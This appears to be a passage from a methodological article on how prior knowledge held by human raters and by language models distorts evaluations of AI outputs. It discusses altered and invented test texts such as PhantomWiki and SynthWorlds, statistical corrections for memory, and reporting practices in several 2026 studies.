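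| From memory of *Cinderella* | Ilsa (right) | Ilsa (wrong) |
| By guessing from the question | Karin (wrong) | Karin (wrong) |
| By reading the text | Ilsa (right) | Berit (right) |

The guess is Karin because a governor's son seems most likely to marry someone of his own rank. Only the second version shows whether the model relied on *Cinderella*, and only on questions that the change affects. A model that never reads the text can still answer from memory that Ilsa lost a shoe on the stairs. If one question in ten concerns a reversed event, such a model could score 90%.

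With enough reversed answers, researchers can estimate how often a model relies on memory. Suppose it answers a share r of the questions from memory, whatever the text contains, and reads the text for the rest with accuracy a. If its memory of the original is always right, it scores

original: r + (1 − r)·a

reversed: (1 − r)·a

The difference between a model's accuracy on the original text and on the reversed text is r, the share of questions it answers from memory. A model that falls from 90% to 70% answered 20% of the questions from memory and the other 80% by reading, with 87.5% accuracy (0.7/0.8). This estimate of r is too high if the reversed text is harder to read than the original.

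The wrong answers help distinguish reliance on memory from confusion. A model that relies on memory will choose the original answer, in this case Ilsa, while a confused model should also choose Karin some of the time. A careless reader might choose Ilsa even without remembering the original, since she is the heroine. Reversing a similar event in a story absent from the model's training data would show how often that happens.

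### Changing facts and rules

A writer can fix everything that a reversal affects in a short tale, but real facts have far more connections. In *PhantomWiki*, Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) give the example of changing Mozart's birth date to 2025. The researchers would also have to change the article on Beethoven, because it mentions that the two might have met in 1787. Otherwise, a model that noticed the contradiction might reject the new date for good reasons, and its answer would be marked wrong.

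Changing a rule avoids some of this trouble, because researchers can compute the new answers. For example, they might ask for 25 + 36 in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The correct answer is 62, but a model that falls back on base 10 will answer 61. A general understanding of addition still helps the model, as it should, but remembered base-10 sums don't.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compares models on usual and changed versions of tasks, and checks whether the model understood the change. In the base 9 example, the check might be to ask which number follows 18 (the answer is 20). According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the experiment covered 11 tasks and three models (GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2). The models usually did better than chance on the changed tasks but substantially worse than on the usual ones. GPT-4 did worse even though it usually passed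 the check, so misunderstanding the new rule can't be the whole reason.

Lack of practice could also explain a drop in score. Most people who understand base 9 would probably make more mistakes in it than in base 10, even though they don't recite memorized answers in either. The drop therefore puts an upper limit on the role of memorized answers. These results are also old, and newer models may handle such changes better, as GPT-5 did when Lee and colleagues gave it wrong reference answers.

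### People who never existed

Researchers can avoid contradictions with real facts by using entirely invented texts. The program PhantomWiki invents a population by building family trees, linking people as friends at random, and giving each person a name, a birth date, a job and a hobby. It then writes a short article about each person from fixed sentence patterns, and the model receives only these articles.

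The program also generates the questions, such as who the nephew of David's friend is. It stores the facts and the definitions of family relationships as a logic program, which works out every answer, so no human has to read the text to supply the correct answers. A model can still use the meaning of "nephew" from its training, but it needs the text to identify David's friends.

Gong and colleagues tested models that are now out of date. GPT-4o, instructed to reason step by step, had an F1 score of 51 out of 100 when the articles covered 50 invented people and 41 when they covered 500. Models answered nearly all of the simplest questions correctly and almost none that took 15 or more steps. The models had no facts about these people to recall, so the failures must come from difficulty finding and combining information in the articles.

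Among 50 people there are 1,225 possible friendships, and therefore 2^1,225 possible networks, so a new population almost certainly won't match one in the training data. Gong and colleagues did not test whether the method resists memorization, leaving that to future work. Even if no population repeats, a developer could use the program, which anyone can run, to generate thousands of other populations and train a model on them. The model would then get better at these particular kinds of questions.

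### The same facts under two sets of names

A low score on an invented population doesn't show how much better the model would have done with familiar material. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, therefore built two versions of the same collection of more than 6,000 pages, using facts from Wikidata, a public database. In one version, they renamed the people, places and organizations consistently and shifted all dates by 39 years. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale.

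GPT-5-mini first wrote the pages with invented names, and the researchers then had it replace those with the real names. If it had started with the real names, it might have added things it already knew, such as mentioning Vienna on a page about Austria. The ground truth comes from the database. Two researchers checked 798 facts on a sample of pages and found that the pages contradicted none of them.

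The invented version keeps the real world's structure, so a model might still recognize someone from their connections. Gu and colleagues therefore told GPT-5-mini that the names were false, asked it to identify the subject of each page, and removed every page it got right. This check is stricter than a normal test, where the model isn't told that the names are false. But a more capable model might still recognize some of the remaining pages.

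The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on questions that combine facts from several pages.

| What the model received | GPT-5-mini, real names | GPT-5-mini, invented names | gpt-oss-120b, real names | gpt-oss-120b, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 43.5 | 22.1 |
| Results of repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 23.6 |
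| Ten pages, including all those needed | 88.1 | 90.1 | 73.6 | 82.8 |

When the model received only the question, almost all of its score came from memory. Real names also gave it a large advantage when it had to search, partly because the search tool, which itself relies on a language model, found more of the right pages. But when the model received all the pages it needed, it did better with invented names, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. Gu and colleagues suggest that memory had interfered with its use of the pages.

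Most tests of summaries resemble the last row, since the model receives the full text. The result is good evidence against the objection that unfamiliar names make a text harder to read. It also fits the small drops for questions about *Friends*, where the excerpt contained the answer. Memory matters more when a model has to choose which pages to read. In another task, GPT-5-mini had to reach a target page by clicking links. It succeeded 52% of the time with real names and 31% with invented ones, even though it could read every page it visited. With real names, a model can choose links using facts from memory, such as that Ghent is in Belgium.

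### Little-known and constructed languages

Experimenters can hide a source from raters by using a language that few people know. They supply a grammar, a word list or some translated sentences and ask about new sentences. The published rules determine the correct answer for a constructed language, but researchers need speakers or linguists for a natural one. Gu and colleagues mention LINGOLY, a test made from olympiad-level puzzles in little-known and extinct languages.

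Raters can apply their general knowledge of how languages work even to a language they have never seen. If *tam* means "bird," *tamu* means "birds" and *sel* means "fish," they can guess that several fish are *selu*. Language puzzles are meant to test this kind of reasoning, but an experimenter who wants raters to depend entirely on the model has to avoid questions they can solve by analogy.

An established constructed language and one invented for the experiment serve different purposes. Lojban, which Recchia and colleagues used, has textbooks and dictionaries online, so a model can learn it in training, but most raters know nothing about it. This makes it suitable for studying how people oversee a more knowledgeable model, but not for testing how well the model learns from a grammar it has just received. Neither the raters nor the model knows a newly invented language at first, and the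 experimenter can create an information gap by showing the grammar only to the model.

Translating a famous novel into such a language would hide its wording but not its plot. A model able to read the translation could still recognize the story, as GPT-4 recognized renamed films.

### Simple and predictable texts

Invented texts may be too easy to check. PhantomWiki's articles average about 160 tokens and consist of sentences like "The job of David is a farmer." Gu and colleagues criticize such texts as overly simple. Gong and colleagues used fixed sentence patterns because articles written by Llama 3.3 70B contained factual errors, which would have made the ground truth unreliable. In SynthWorlds, a newer model wrote more natural pages accurately, with many automatic checks, for a total of $372.

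Even so, these pages are encyclopedia entries, and a rater can check most claims about them by finding one sentence. That was often not enough for the novels in *FABLES*. Researchers can make questions about invented people harder by adding steps, but tracing a long chain of relatives doesn't require a rater to interpret an unreliable narrator or a motive that the author only hints at. Doing well on such material is weak evidence that a rater could check a summary of a novel.

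Another weakness of model-written texts is that a related model may guess the ending of an invented plot without reading it, because models trained on similar data have probably learned similar ideas of how stories go. Choosing the facts separately prevents this. GPT-5-mini wrote the pages and questions of SynthWorlds, but the facts came from the database and the names from another model. Given only the questions, GPT-5-mini scored 0.2, the lowest of the four models tested.

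The writing could still favor models related to the one that produced it. GPT-5-mini scored highest of the four models when given the right pages, which may be because its own prose is easier for it to process or because it is better at reading comprehension in general. Comparing real and invented names can't separate these explanations because GPT-5-mini wrote both versions. Researchers could test this by having another company's model write pages from the same facts and checking whether GPT-5-mini's lead shrinks.

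### Tests with people

Among these studies, only Recchia and colleagues, who used a constructed language, had people judge a model's answers. The evidence on renamed novels, changed rules, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds comes from models. Yang and Jin used ratings from human readers, but those readers had read the original books.

Jiang and Ferraro checked whether people could still answer questions after renaming. Three graduate students answered 100 multiple-choice questions about excerpts from a television series, first with the original names and then with new ones. The scores of the two who had never seen the series changed by +0.9 and −2.7 points, while the score of the one who knew it fell by 7.2. Nobody considered any question unsolvable after renaming. These results fit the idea that renaming mainly removes prior knowledge, but only one participant knew the series. Everyone also saw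 the same questions twice, so remembering their first answers could have hidden some of the harm from renaming. The figures are uncertain too, because the main text gives the largest change as 2.2 points, and changes over 100 questions should be whole numbers.

Answering questions is also a different task from judging a model's answers, so altered texts could affect raters in ways these experiments can't reveal. If the ending has been changed, a rater who recognizes *Cinderella* behind Ilsa and Berit will have a firm false belief about it, and may reject a correct summary because it has the governor's son marry the stepsister. To avoid this, researchers can recruit people who don't know the original or tell raters that events may differ from a story they recognize.

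## Measuring what raters and models knew, and correcting for it

New and invented texts don't suit every study. A hospital testing how well its doctors catch mistakes in AI-written advice needs them to use their medical training, which wouldn't help them judge advice about invented diseases. Researchers who can't remove prior knowledge can still measure it and account for it in their analysis.

### Asking before anyone sees an output

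Suppose raters will check a model's answers to two-option questions about several novels. Before showing them any answers, the researchers ask whether they have read each novel in full, read part of it, seen a film or read a summary of it, or never come across it. If the only choices were yes and no, someone who had watched a film of *The Count of Monte Cristo* would say no and be grouped with people who know nothing about the story. Some people also claim to have read books they haven't, and the researchers could see how common this is by including a few invented titles.

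The timing matters because hindsight bias would distort the answers of raters who had just read a model's account of the plot.

Next, raters see each question with its options and state how likely they think each option is. If they only picked an option, researchers couldn't tell a lucky guess from a memory. A rater who remembers the scene might say 95%, while one who is guessing between two options should say 50%. Michael's team scored judges only on their final probabilities, but researchers can also score the initial ones with a rule that rewards honest estimates. One such rule, based on the Brier score, deducts the squared difference between 1 and the probability the rater gave to the right answer. A rater who is 70% sure of an answer loses 0.21 points on average by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

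A summary has no answer options, so raters could instead write down what they remember of the plot or answer a few questions about events that a good summary should mention.

Stating a probability may affect a rater's later judgment, because a rater who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. Researchers can check this by not asking a random group of raters for a probability and comparing their final accuracy with everyone else's.

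The model also answers every question several times without the source, with the options in different orders. Its score on these trials reflects both memory and clues in the questions, and can miss some of what the model remembers. The researchers therefore also need the source's publication date and, where possible, a memorization test such as filling in missing names.

It helps to measure both exposure and initial probabilities because the two can fail to match. Someone who read a novel years ago may give each option 50% and then remember the scene when the model quotes it, while a rater who has never read the book may be 90% sure of one answer because the other sounds odd.

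### Separating the rater's knowledge from the model's

The researchers can now sort the judgments by whether the rater had read the source and whether the model had seen it in training. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Model has not seen the source | Model has seen the source |
|---|---|---|
| Rater has not read the source | 62% | 70% |
| Rater has read the source | 80% | 84% |

A study of oversight ability on unfamiliar material is after the 62%. Having read the source adds 18 points when the model hasn't seen it and 14 when it has, or 16 on average. The model's exposure adds 8 points when the rater hasn't read the source and 4 when they have, or 6 on average. If the effects simply added up, accuracy with both would be 62 + 18 + 8 = 88%. The difference between that and the actual 84% is the interaction:

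84 − 80 − 70 + 62 = −4 points

A negative interaction makes sense if informed raters catch more of the model's mistakes. Suppose memory raises the model's own accuracy from 55% to 75%. Suppose also that raters who haven't read the source accept 80% of the model's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while raters who have read the source accept 89% and 31%. These rates reproduce all four accuracies in the table. Memory helps uninformed raters more, mainly because they would have accepted most of the mistakes the model no longer makes.

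The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. Statistical models of right and wrong judgments usually use odds (80% accuracy is odds of 4 to 1). If each kind of knowledge multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by a fixed factor, accuracy with both would be 85%, only one point above the 84% in the table. An interaction of −4 points would therefore be weak evidence that the two kinds of knowledge affect each other.

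A study that didn't record whether raters and models already knew the sources would report a single number. If half of its judgments came from raters who had read the source, and the model had seen every source, that number would be 77%, which is 15 points too high. Recruiting only raters who were new to the sources would lower it to 70%, which is still 8 points too high because of the model's memory.

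Comparing people who have already read a book with those who haven't, or old books with new ones, mixes the effect of prior knowledge with other differences. People who have read many novels may also be better at judging arguments about them, and old novels differ from new ones in style. Random assignment avoids both problems. The researchers could have a random half of the raters read the source first, although people remember a book they read last week better than one they read ten years ago. They could also take a model with downloadable weights and train it further on a random half of a set of unpublished stories. *CleanScore* used a similar approach when it deliberately leaked test questions to a model.

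Small studies can measure the rater's effect but not the interaction. With the accuracies in the table, the 16-point average effect would be twice its standard error with about 30 independent judgments in each of the four groups. The interaction would need about 1,850 in each group to meet the same standard.

### Three corrections

The simplest correction is to drop the most knowledgeable raters, as Bowman and colleagues did. In the earlier example, raters know 30% of the items and judge those with 95% accuracy and the rest with 65%, for 74% overall. If half of the raters know 10% of the items and the other half know 50%, dropping the better-informed half lowers measured accuracy to 68%. That is still 3 points too high, and it discards half the data. If the people who know more are also better at checking a model's claims, the study also loses some of its best overseers. Often it is enough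 to drop only a rater's judgments of items they already know, because someone who has read *Dracula* can still judge a summary of *Middlemarch*.

Researchers can also drop the items that raters answer correctly in a blind test. This is more precise, but it wastes data. If a rater knows 30 of 100 two-option items, they should get those 30 right and guess about 35 of the other 70 correctly. Dropping all 65 leaves 35 items that the rater didn't know, but it also discards 35 that were just as unfamiliar. This raises the standard error of accuracy on unfamiliar items from 5.7 to 8.1 points.

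If the luck is random, this makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, but false beliefs do bias it. Suppose the rater is firmly wrong about 10 of the 70 unfamiliar items. None of those 10 get dropped, so they go from 14% of the unfamiliar items to 25% of those that remain, which makes the test of the oversight method harder than intended.

If researchers use a blind test to drop the items a rater already gets right, they can't also use it as the baseline for lift. The rater got all the remaining items wrong, so blind accuracy on them is 0%, and a method that reached 65% would seem to add 65 points. But if the rater had only been guessing, a second blind test would give about 50%, and the real gain would be about 15 points. Researchers also lose far more items if they drop an item for every rater when any one of them gets it right. If five raters guess independently on 70 two-choice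 items, only about two items will be left.

The researchers can waste fewer items by asking about each fact three times, with different wording and a different wrong option each time, and dropping an item only if the rater is right every time. A rater who guesses will be right all three times on about 9 of the 70 unfamiliar items, so 61 remain instead of 35. The gain is smaller if raters remember their first guess and repeat it. A model asked each question in a new session has no record of its earlier guesses, but it may still favor the same option, so consistent answers don't prove that it knows the source.

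Asking raters how confident they are also helps and takes less time. Researchers could drop only the items where a rater gave the right answer a probability of at least 90%. Raters who are guessing and report their confidence honestly will say 50%, so nearly all of their lucky guesses stay in the data. The remaining items will still include some that raters half-remember, and some lucky guesses by overconfident raters will still be dropped.

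A statistical model can keep every judgment. A simple version is

log-odds of a correct judgment = rater + item + b₁·R + b₂·M + b₃·R·M

R is 1 if the rater knew the source and 0 otherwise, and M is defined the same way for the model under test. The first two terms account for differences in rater skill and item difficulty. Setting R and M to 0 estimates accuracy when neither the rater nor the model had prior knowledge. Researchers can replace R with the probability the rater initially gave the right answer, which preserves the difference between a vague memory and a firm one.

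Errors in the measurements carry over into the estimate. If researchers record only 20 of the 30 known items as known, the other 10 are counted as unfamiliar and raise the measured accuracy on unfamiliar items from 65% to 69%. And if almost every rater has read the source, the estimate for people who haven't will depend mostly on the form of the equation. Still, a statistical model is usually the best choice when researchers have good measurements, because it doesn't discard data and can account for the rater's and the AI model's knowledge together. Rerunning the analysis without the judgments from informed raters is a useful check.

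### Three studies from 2026

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked raters about prior exposure. People and models read short descriptions of the ideas behind 120 management papers and guessed which of four journal tiers had published each paper. The human raters were 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers. For each idea, they reported whether they had come across it or its source paper before, and rated their familiarity with the topic and their confidence from 1 to 5. The exposure question matters because a rater who recognizes a paper may know where it appeared, and some of the editors may have handled it as a submission.

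The researchers found that neither familiarity nor confidence significantly predicted whether an expert was right (for familiarity, the correlation was 0.013). But they reported no results for the exposure question in their account of the human evaluation, and they filtered out only junior researchers who had rushed. Familiarity can't replace exposure, since a scholar may know a topic well without having seen a particular paper on it.

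Experts' prior exposure to the papers probably doesn't undermine the main result, because it would raise the experts' scores. Individual experts were right 36.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing and 59.2% for the best model trained for the task. If the experts had recognized 5% of the papers and always known the tier of those, they would have scored about 33% on the rest. To limit the models' prior knowledge, Gong and colleagues used only papers published after June 2025, though they note that they can't verify what commercial models were trained on.

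*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) excluded items that depended on outside knowledge. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They then rated how much they agreed with each of an AI judge's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The analysis left out 8 of the 34 altered scores, either because the experts' own scores showed no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. The experts disagreed with 44% of the remaining false scores and 10% of the AI's accurate scores.

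The need for outside knowledge thus affected which items Dong and colleagues analyzed, but they describe the experts only by their degrees and teaching experience, not by what each one knew about the four subjects. Their result therefore applies to errors that a viewer can detect from the video alone. One video contained an error that takes outside knowledge to detect. It covered meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. The AI judge detected the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one wrote that they didn't know enough to judge it. If the researchers had recorded who had studied biology, they could have checked whether that background helped people catch such errors.

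Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ManimAgent*, tested an AI system that turns a section of a scientific paper into a short animation. They state that none of their 54 raters had prior exposure to the papers. If so, they had no need to split the results by exposure, and they didn't. But their three background questions covered the raters' academic discipline, how often they read research papers and their experience with visualizations, not their knowledge of the papers in the test.

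The statement is hard to believe because about 77% of the raters named computer science or AI as their main field, and at least some of them had probably come across *Attention Is All You Need*, a test paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. Raters could read the section and a list of its key claims, so prior knowledge gave them less of an advantage than in a study that hides the source. But a rater who already understands the paper may find a confusing animation clear. Nobody can check the individual ratings for this effect, because Jiang and colleagues deleted them within 14 days.

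### What papers usually report

Surveys of human evaluation suggest that most papers give some information about their raters, but often not much. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) found that 83% of 173 papers gave the number of raters and 71% gave their background, counting papers that only named the platform where they found the raters.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published from 2018 to 2025. Reporting improved over that period, and papers frequently described the raters' expertise. But they often left out the raters' training, their language proficiency and how far they agreed, especially when the task was to evaluate a model. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers by hand and gave credit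 for even incomplete information. Still, only about half of the papers included the instructions for raters or explained the choice of qualities to rate.

Neither of the 2026 surveys describes a category for whether raters already knew the source, so they don't show how often papers report it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' method could include it. They score each task by the share of relevant details the paper reports, and count raters' social background as relevant only for tasks involving subjective or social meaning. Prior exposure could count as relevant whenever raters might have come across the source before the study.

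Raters' expertise is a poor measure of whether they have already seen the material they are judging. *ReviewScore* (2025), in which researchers evaluated peer reviews, is unusually thorough in describing its raters. It lists how many papers each had published and how relevant their assigned papers were to them, with an average relevance of 4.06 out of 5. This close match means the raters could probably follow the papers, but it also makes it more likely that they had already read some of them.

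Judge models need the same attention, since they are replacing some human raters. Mei and colleagues found that the share of papers on long-form text generation that used human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025.

For readers to judge how much prior knowledge affected a result, a paper should report at least:

- how many raters already knew each source, and how and when the researchers asked them
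- how accurate the same raters were, or what probabilities they gave, before they saw any output
- how accurate the model was with and without the source, when the source was published and when the model's training data ends
- the blind accuracy and training cutoff of any judge model
- accuracy for each combination of what the rater and the model knew, with the number of judgments behind it
- which raters and items the researchers excluded, and what the results would have been with them included
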